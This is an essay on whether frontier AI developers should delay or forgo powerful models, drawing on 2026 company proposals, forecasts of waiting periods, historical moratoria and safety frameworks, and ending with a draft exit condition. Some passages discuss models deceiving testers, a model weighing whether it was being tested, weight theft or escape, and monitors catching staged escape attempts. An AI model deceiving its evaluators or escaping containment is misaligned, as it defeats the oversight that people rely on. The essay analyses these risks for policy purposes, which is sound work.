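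In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the entrepreneur Jeremy Howard suggested a simpler arrangement, in which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier could not then advance, by definition. That isn't quite right, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, and other companies could then use the rival's model to do the same. Howard was objecting that Anthropic warned of the danger while keeping its best model for its own research, and he did not want to slow AI down himself.

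On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

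"Pacing" can mean something much milder than a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That slowdown would be relative to an expected acceleration, so AI progress might never appear to slow.

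In his September essay, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which it committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said this would need government help because some forms of cooperation were legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He emphasised that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

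Amodei thought the slowdown proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he considered models a "gold mine" of such lessons. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if pacing gave them even another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time well.

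### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve later frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He also called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

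Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the proposed legal one. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers may use the new model during those two weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company calls the wait an experiment and that it could get longer over time. Besides postponing its next pre-training run, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, Parekh reports. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of the dozens already moved.

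| Proposal or decision in 2026 | What it would delay | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June report | Frontier development at several companies, if they all agree | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing yet, since it asks only for the tools | Not specified |
| Amodei's September essay | Gains in capability across the industry | An extra year or two, he hopes |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first |
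| Amodei's proposed thresholds | Training or deployment of a model with inadequate safeguards | Until its safeguards catch up |
| Anthropic's own wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days |
| Anthropic's next model | Pre-training | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's general releases | Public access to new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve |

None of these would forgo a model or a level of capability. All assume that development eventually continues, and most would allow some of it during the delay.

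A waiting period would delay superintelligence by more than its own length, because it would apply to each new frontier model in turn. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay, and a 14-day wait a 37-day delay. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers can keep working with their current best model, which is only slightly behind.

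Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates for a 14-day wait were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Häggström calculated that a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would gain at most 84 days, generously assuming that research stopped during each wait.

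Both sets of forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. But the forecasts fall well short of Amodei's stated goal of gaining an extra year or two. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not achieve his goal.

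A law would also solve only part of the problem of rivals. It would bind every leading US company, so none of them would lose ground to another by obeying it. But if Chinese companies did not slow down, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and roughly two-thirds of a six-to-12-month lead. Amodei proposes slowing China with tighter export controls on chips while seeking agreement on safety. In Mowshowitz's account of the November essay, he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

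### Who should set the pace

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as Anthropic's in June. According to *What's Happening Now*, OpenAI said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to decide the rules. Anthropic also wanted a coordinated system, so the two companies disagreed less than this suggests. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September essay.

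Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader write the rules. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that it did not lead Amodei to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

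Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators, who would have to confirm that a company was keeping its promise to wait. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, who can threaten heavy fines. He argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's funders would not be independent, and that those who aren't paid well would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

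In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this question by proposing that the law require evaluators at every frontier company and allow the government to block training as well as releases. He doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators, and Anthropic's delays remain voluntary until such a law passes.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Karpf has a similar suspicion but wants the government to act more forcefully, for example by holding companies liable for the harm their products cause. A company's motives for proposing rules for its own industry don't show whether a 60-day wait would reduce risk, though it is reasonable to suspect them. A wait that began only when a company had a significantly stronger model would most affect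 whichever company was ahead, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic.

Other critics think a pause would not work, or would address the wrong danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that frontier AI's dependence on enormous computing infrastructure complicates monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, accepted Anthropic's warning but thought it understated how hard the technology would be to control. The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026) disputes the premise that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If IGP is right, a pause meant to prevent such a system would add little safety while still bringing all the losses of waiting.

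In response to the June report, Tom's Hardware predicted that no company this far into the race would slow down, least of all Anthropic. Within six months, OpenAI had paused parts of its training twice and Anthropic had postponed its next run. Those decisions show that a leading company will accept a few weeks' delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but they are much weaker evidence that one would wait long enough to lose its lead.

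## When is forgoing a model better than waiting?

Waiting makes sense only if the model will become safer and the developer will be able to tell that it has. Otherwise, the developer gives up months of benefits for nothing. While it waits, it also has to guard the weights and keep refusing people who expect the model to come out eventually. Forgoing the model avoids these problems, which get worse if safeguards improve slowly, because a longer wait gives thieves more time to steal the weights and impatient executives more chances to push the release through.

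### When the danger does not fall

If the three months of work in the ALARP example achieved nothing, the delay would still cost £2.49bn, so the developer should either release the model at once or forgo it at a cost of £9.83bn. With £500bn of possible harm and a disproportion factor of 10, it would have to forgo the model if the risk was above about 1 in 510. Under Bostrom's timing rule, never launching is likewise the best choice only when the risk is extremely high and safety progress is negligible.

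Even when developers are making progress on a repair, it can come too late to be useful. If the repair takes 18 months and customers will have moved to a better model within 12, a developer that waits will forgo the model anyway, after paying to store it for a year.

The developer would have stronger evidence that the danger will never fall if a safeguard failed for a reason more work cannot change. A few disappointing months of safety research would not be enough. Open-weight models are the clearest case, since determined users can restore abilities that a developer has tried to remove. For hosted models, the evidence on misuse suggests that safeguards can improve, because developers have made their filters much harder to bypass. Before concluding that the danger is permanent, the developer would also have to rule out protection from outside the model, such as fixes to the software it could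 attack.

### When no test can show that it has fallen

An AI system may become safer without anyone being able to prove it. In Bostrom's model, where a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If those two risks seem equally likely at the start, a developer needs 26 passes in a row before the odds favour the lower one by 20 to 1, and a system with a 10% risk has about a 6% chance of passing them all. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,740 passes in a row.

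Extra tests do not help if the model can fool the testers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines AI deception as an AI system misleading people or other agents about what it knows, intends or can do. A dangerous model that always deceived its testers would pass as often as a safe one, so the developer could not use the results to distinguish them. Mythos 5.2 often considered whether it was being tested, though that does not prove it deceived anyone.

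A developer could check its tests by having colleagues of the testers plant faults in some models, then giving the testers a mix of faulty and sound ones. If the testers passed the faulty models as often as the sound ones, the tests would be useless for that kind of fault. That result would show only that today's tests are inadequate, which is a reason to wait for better ones. To justify forgoing the model, the developer would also need a reason to think that better tests will not come.

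Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to offering an argument for forgoing advanced AI permanently. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a worldwide ban on it. An online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, argues that people cannot yet reliably tell a working solution to the alignment problem from one that merely seems to work. It compares AI researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to make gold. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the problem is fundamentally unsolvable, so even their argument supports a very long delay rather than a permanent halt.

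### When keeping the model is dangerous

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, explained that the United States had given up biological weapons because they would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them. The weights of a frontier model are similar, since they are very expensive to train but cheap to copy.

The risk of theft or escape has to be fairly large before it changes the result of the ALARP test. In the example, forgoing the model instead of delaying it cost an extra £7.34bn and removed only £0.1bn of expected harm. At a factor of 10, forgoing would pass if theft or escape added about a 1 in 790 chance of the same catastrophe over the model's life, which is more than six times the risk from releasing the model.

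Intrusion tests by outside experts and the developer's own record of leaks and escapes would be good evidence on this point. The Hugging Face incident suggests the danger is real, though developers can improve their security.

Withholding a model from release doesn't remove the risk of theft if the weights stay on the company's servers. To remove it, the developer has to delete the weights or never train the model. It can still train a similarly capable model later, once its security is good enough. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to forgo a particular model, but a much weaker reason to forgo its level of capability.

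### When the prospect of release creates pressure

Joy's account of the first atomic bomb shows how a project can outlast its original purpose. Robert Oppenheimer led the work because he feared Hitler might get the bomb. After Germany's defeat, some physicists felt they should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for carrying on. Joy thinks the work most likely continued because of momentum, as the first test was almost ready. But that is only his interpretation, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

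Even modest pressure to release a model adds up over a long delay. Suppose a developer reviews its decision every quarter, and each review has a 10% chance of ending in a release that the evidence does not support. Over two years, the chance of a premature release is about 57%.

Outsiders would need the records of those reviews to find out whether this is happening. It would be a bad sign if managers had relaxed the required test results without learning anything new about safety, or if their bonuses depended on the launch date. A promise never to release the model reduces the pressure only if the promise is hard to reverse, and even then the pressure may move to the next model. This is therefore a better argument for forgoing a level of capability than for forgoing a single model, because there would be no successor at that level to rush.

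### One model or a whole level of capability

Forgoing one model can cost little more than delaying it. Suppose a model would give its users £1bn of benefit a month but needs three months of repairs. The developer could instead drop it and wait five months for a safer successor with the same abilities.

| Decision | Loss in the first year | Loss in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model, then release it | £3bn | None |
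| Drop the model and release the successor | £5bn | None |
| Give up the level of capability | £12bn | £12bn |

Dropping the model costs users £2bn more than repairing it, and the developer also wastes a training run. If the successor were ready in three months, dropping the model would cost users no more than repairing it. OpenAI probably gave up a similar amount when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, as did Anthropic when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale.

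The successor has to be safer. If it has the same flaw, the developer has lost five months and one model without reducing the risk. The developer also has to be right about when the successor will arrive, because users lose another £1bn for every month it is late.

Permanently giving up the level of capability loses £12bn a year. At the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, the total loss has a present value of about £343bn, even if demand never grows. Bostrom similarly objects to forgoing superintelligence because people would keep dying of disease and old age, and humanity would remain exposed to other threats that superintelligence might reduce.

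The case for forgoing a model depends heavily on what else could provide the same benefits. If narrower AI tools could supply 80% of them, the yearly loss would fall to £2.4bn, or about £69bn in total at present value. Anyone who wants to forgo a capability therefore needs evidence about the alternatives as well as the danger.

### Who argues for forgoing?

Joy came closer than most to defending permanent forgoing, with no condition for resuming. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves, so that one accident or attack might do unlimited damage. He considered building defences, but thought they would arrive too late or be just as dangerous. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic alternative, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. He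 wrote that some knowledge "is best forgone", and gave no test for when to take it up again. He also praised the United States for abandoning biological weapons "without preconditions".

Joy did not say exactly which work should stop. He thought people would first have to agree on what they wanted and where they were headed. He also recognised that these technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them for ordinary commercial uses. An early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic.

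Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and any work that materially advances towards it. The treaty would have "unlimited duration", which suggests forgoing superintelligence permanently, but the preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions". Member countries would review the treaty every three years.

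Unlimited duration is normal for a treaty and does not make it permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited period, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Their own draft treaty would be difficult to reopen. A majority of a 15-member council could change technical limits, but any single country could block an amendment to the main text. If 100 countries joined and each independently had a 95% chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.6%.

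Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest using biotechnology to make some researchers more intelligent, then giving them years or decades to solve the alignment problem. So they want a very long delay, but their treaty sets no condition for ending it. They left out any plan for resuming AI development because they thought countries would find it harder to agree on that than on stopping.

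By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a delay. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Meeting both conditions would allow governments to lift the prohibition but not require them to.

Supporters of the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence disagree about whether it seeks a lasting ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, also takes it to apply to roughly present conditions. Another signatory, writing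 in Asia Times, describes it as a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause.

The actor Stephen Fry goes further than the text he signed, telling the institute that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never truthfully agree that it was controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary, which also suggests forgoing them. Both think less powerful AI would provide the benefits people want, but neither gives figures to support this.

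### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have considered a similar choice about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

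In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They warned that the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. Most of the group had initially doubted that the danger was serious. Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards creating mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

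Several of the conditions for forgoing apply to mirror bacteria. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could spread such defences across whole ecosystems. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and a malicious scientist could remove the dependence fairly easily. Laboratory accidents happen even under strict containment.

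Forgoing mirror bacteria would also sacrifice few benefits. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without the bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore propose no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules. They would prohibit research that aims to create a mirror organism and stop anyone from making a complete set of its genes or proteins.

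The recommendation against creating mirror life holds "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers could gather some of that evidence without building the organism. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a British research centre's plans for low-risk experiments on whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria. The centre's computer simulations have suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against the bacteria, which strengthens the case for the prohibition. The evidence on immune systems is less certain.

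Support for a formal ban on mirror life research is incomplete. By February 2026, a UNESCO committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium and several American funders had refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, but Ireland found no moratorium in force. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that when the organisers of a meeting polled 125 participants, including biosafety officers and scientists, 42% were unsure whether to prohibit such research.

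### A third option, or a long delay?

The scientists' position falls between forgoing and delaying. They have named something that would make them reconsider, so they have not forgone mirror bacteria outright. But unlike a developer that delays a model, they do not intend to go ahead later.

That difference in intention affects what people do in the meantime. A developer that delays a model assigns staff to meet the exit condition and may keep the weights ready. Under the default against mirror life, nobody should be working towards the organism, and the experiments are meant to measure the danger. If the results are unclear, the default stands. This removes much of the pressure for early release, so the default can reasonably be called a third option, even though it would look like a long delay in hindsight if the evidence changed.

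Forgoing a technology permanently is sometimes better than keeping the decision open. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being dangerous and, as in the earlier two-period example, releasing it is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it is dangerous. If compelling evidence would emerge for one in ten safe technologies, being able to reopen the decision has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 0.1 × 100, or 4. But if misleading evidence would also clear a fraction *f* of dangerous ones, the expected loss is 0.6 × *f* × 500, or 300*f*. Permanent forgoing is better if *f* is above 1 in 75. A decision to forgo that can be reopened therefore needs a very demanding standard of evidence for reopening it.

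The same default would be harder to apply to frontier AI in general, because the benefits are much larger, rival companies are already building similar models, and researchers often need the finished model to find out how dangerous it is. Rivals could eventually become a problem for mirror life too. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that further progress could increase the number of people able to attempt it, as Ireland reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026).

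A narrower default seems more practical. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Swiss foundation GESDA, reports that its adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines on mirror biology instead of sweeping global frameworks. An AI developer could similarly decide never to publish the weights of a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, unless compelling evidence showed that users could not restore that ability after the developer removed it. The developer could still offer the model as a hosted service with filters, so users would lose only the benefits that depend on having the weights.

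## What ends a delay, and how can it fail to end well?

A developer's delay can become permanent, so that people lose the model's benefits even though no one decided that the danger justified it. The delay can also lapse before the safeguards are ready, which exposes the public to much the same danger a few months later.

### How a delay hardens into a ban

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". One way he suggests this might happen is that people discount imminent consequences far more steeply than distant ones. He gives the example of someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Ordinary discounting could explain this only if the swimmer's discount rate were about 50% a minute. The people in charge of a launch might likewise think "not today" each time the date arrived.

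Suppose launching a model does 10 units of harm at once, through risk and disruption, and brings 15 units of benefit later. Each quarter of delay reduces the benefit by 1. Launching now is worth 5 and launching next quarter is worth 4, so launching now is better. But suppose the people in charge give half weight to everything beyond the current quarter. Launching now then looks like a loss of 2.5 and launching next quarter looks like a gain of 2, so they wait. When the next quarter arrives, the harm is immediate again, and they postpone again. After five quarters, the benefit has shrunk to 10 and launching brings no net gain.

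Bostrom's other mechanism can prolong a delay even if no one is inconsistent. If the people with influence over the launch at any given time are neither very old nor very ill, they will have a personal interest in waiting. By the time they would want to launch, a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

Bostrom's timing rule suggests how much replacing the decision-makers could lengthen a delay. Suppose the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the person in charge is 50, considers only their own life expectancy, and has a 0.5% annual chance of dying that doubles every eight years. If that person stays in charge, they launch after about 13 years, when their rising death rate makes further waiting unattractive. If a new 50-year-old takes over every year, the death rate of whoever is in charge never rises, and the launch comes after about 24 years.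 The delay would be permanent only if the people in charge were always as healthy as the 20-year-olds whose death rate Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, since they would gain no extra years from launching.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A leading company's pause is unlikely to become permanent because it expires once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political campaign that stigmatises superintelligence. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else. The arrangements that best restrain rivals are therefore the most likely to last longer than needed.

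### How a delay lapses too early

A company that holds back a model loses sales every week, while the delay mostly protects people outside the company. Even a modest chance of giving in to that pressure at each review adds up, as the earlier example of quarterly reviews showed. Competition makes this worse, because a rival's release can prompt a leading company to end its pause whether or not its safeguards are ready.

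A delay that lapses early can also make later delays harder. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Warnings that nobody heeds can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows.

Investors are an obvious source of pressure to end a delay, but so far there is little sign that they punish short ones. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later it announced that it was postponing its next training run. It also announced that it had paused general releases of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay. Many things can move the price of a newly listed company, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, nor does it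 show how they would react to one that lasted a year.

### Five precedents

Older moratoria give some evidence on how delays end. Three of these five ended within about three years, and two did not.

| Moratorium | Dates | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them |
| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new government policy on such research |
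| New nuclear plants in California | From June 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste |
| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland | November 2005 to at least the end of 2030 | An expiry date, which parliament can move |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Nothing specific, though OpenAI promised a public discussion after six months |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules matched to the danger of each experiment, but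 they kept the most dangerous experiments on hold.

Gain-of-function experiments can make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. The US government stopped funding new ones on influenza, SARS and MERS while its advisers studied the risks and benefits. It lifted the pause when the health department published a framework for reviewing proposals. Officials could therefore end the pause by finishing a document, whether or not the experiments had become safer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research, also to last until officials had written a policy.

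California's legislature restricted new nuclear plants days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure. The state cannot approve a new plant until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. Almost half a century later, the United States still had no permanent repository for that waste. Finland has built one, so the engineering is evidently possible. But the companies that wanted to build plants in California could not make the federal government solve its waste problem.

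Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has since extended it five times. No test result would have obliged parliament to let the moratorium expire. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment, and parliament extended the moratorium a few months later.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, a language model, to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August 2019, then the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two young computer scientists had published their own copy. The delay ended mainly because the danger looked smaller and people could already get a similar model elsewhere, rather than because safeguards had improved.

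### What went with ending, and what with drift

In the three cases where the delay ended, the people who wanted to resume, or the officials responsible for the pause, could do most of the work needed to end it. Berg's group organised a meeting, US officials wrote a policy, and OpenAI studied how people used the smaller models. In California, a different government had to do that work. In Switzerland, opponents of the moratorium could produce research but could not ensure that it influenced the decision.

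The Swiss and California moratoria both drifted, even though the Swiss one has had a review date from the beginning and California's has the most concrete exit condition of the five. Legislation may make hardening more likely, as Bostrom's comparison suggests. Both moratoria that lasted were laws, while scientists, a company and officials could end the others without asking a legislature.

Switzerland's repeated extensions fit two explanations equally well. Bostrom's mechanisms may be at work, with each new parliament finding its own reasons to wait, or the country may simply not want the crops and keep renewing a decision it is happy with. California fits neither of Bostrom's mechanisms, because its restriction continues by default until somebody else acts, and nobody has to keep extending it.

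Five cases can't establish which of these features matters. If ten unrelated features were each equally likely to be present or absent in every case, there would be about a 48% chance that at least one separated the three delays that ended from the two that did not. The five are also not a random sample, and they range from a few laboratories' experiments to a state's electricity supply. A sixth case, the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958, would complicate the pattern further. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that year without a treaty. The moratorium lapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but two years later the three countries banned all except underground tests. They chose that ban deliberately, so its permanence was not a failure.

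None of the five shows a company ending a delay early because it was losing money. GPT-2 is a poor test of that because OpenAI gave the model away. To study commercial pressure, it is more useful to look at how AI companies have rewritten their promises to stop.

### Promises to "stop until"

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with a similar recommendation to stop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

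OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, uses "Critical" for its highest level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised twice in 2025, uses "critical capability levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) applies its strictest promises to "highly capable" models, those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

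| Commitment | When to stop | When to resume | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Risk exceeds the company's own thresholds | Mitigations "keep risks below the thresholds" | No exception |
| NIST | A system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" | No exception |
| EU code | Systemic risks are not acceptable | The developer finds the risks "to be acceptable" | No general exception |
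| OpenAI | At Critical capability, "halt further development" | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | An internal body accepts the case that it is safe to deploy | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Anthropic | It is clearly ahead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | It has a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", or matches its rivals' safeguards | If ahead, it may resume once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

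All three companies' own frameworks have an explicit escape clause for competition, but the three broader commitments do not. The broader commitments are vaguer about when a risk becomes acceptable, though, which gives a company under pressure another way to avoid complying. None of the six sets a deadline for reviewing a halt or explains what happens if the safeguards never become good enough.

OpenAI's exception is the narrowest. It applies if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also promises to stay more protective than that developer. These conditions roughly follow the marginal-risk argument, although OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

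Some of the promises have become weaker. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time it would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other precautions to the same end. The February 2025 version instead relied on internal bodies to approve response plans and safety cases. However, in September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. OpenAI also weakened its promises in April 2025, when it added its exception for rivals.

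Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its requirement to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. That requirement was part of the company's original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had restated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

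Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation it had in mind when it changed the policy. That situation may also be the most common, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

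The company argues for the change by saying that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is stronger for misuse than for the danger that the company's own model escapes, because the company still reduces the danger of escape if it delays alone. A better exception would treat the two dangers differently.

Anthropic has still chosen to wait despite its weaker promises. When it revised the policy in April, Anthropic (2026) stated that it could still pause even where the policy did not require it, and in November it presented its delays as voluntary. Its exceptions may therefore have made little difference so far. But a company that delays only by choice can end the delay whenever it wants, and outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

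Even a firm promise gives limited protection if the company can rewrite it quickly. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety framework in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. But Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them revise those frameworks if they publish the change and a justification.

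### A worked exit condition

The draft below is for a hosted model that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The numbers are illustrative, but each part is meant to prevent one of the failures described above. The draft assumes a government has appointed a regulator with the power to block a release.

| Part | Draft condition |
|---|---|
| Scope | The developer withholds the model from general release but lets vetted defenders use it. |
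| Filters | Outside testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, and none of 3,000 new harmful requests succeeds. |
| Containment | The developer's monitors catch all 300 escape attempts that the testers stage. |
| Repairs | The owners of critical software have had 90 days to fix flaws that the model has found. |
| Testers | The regulator chooses the testers, charges the developer for them and publishes the results within 30 days. |
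| Review date | The regulator reviews the delay every 90 days. Reaching the date does not release the model. |
| Repeated failure | Each retest of the filters takes twice as many hours as the last. After three failures, the developer must change its plan. |
| Extension | The developer may extend the delay once on its own. After that, the regulator must agree, and must name the failed test and the work that could change the result. |
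| Final decision | After a year, the regulator must approve the release, approve a narrower one, or ask the government to decide whether to forgo the capability. |
| Rivals | If a comparable model is on sale with weaker filters, the regulator may relax the filter test but not the containment test. |

#### The test results

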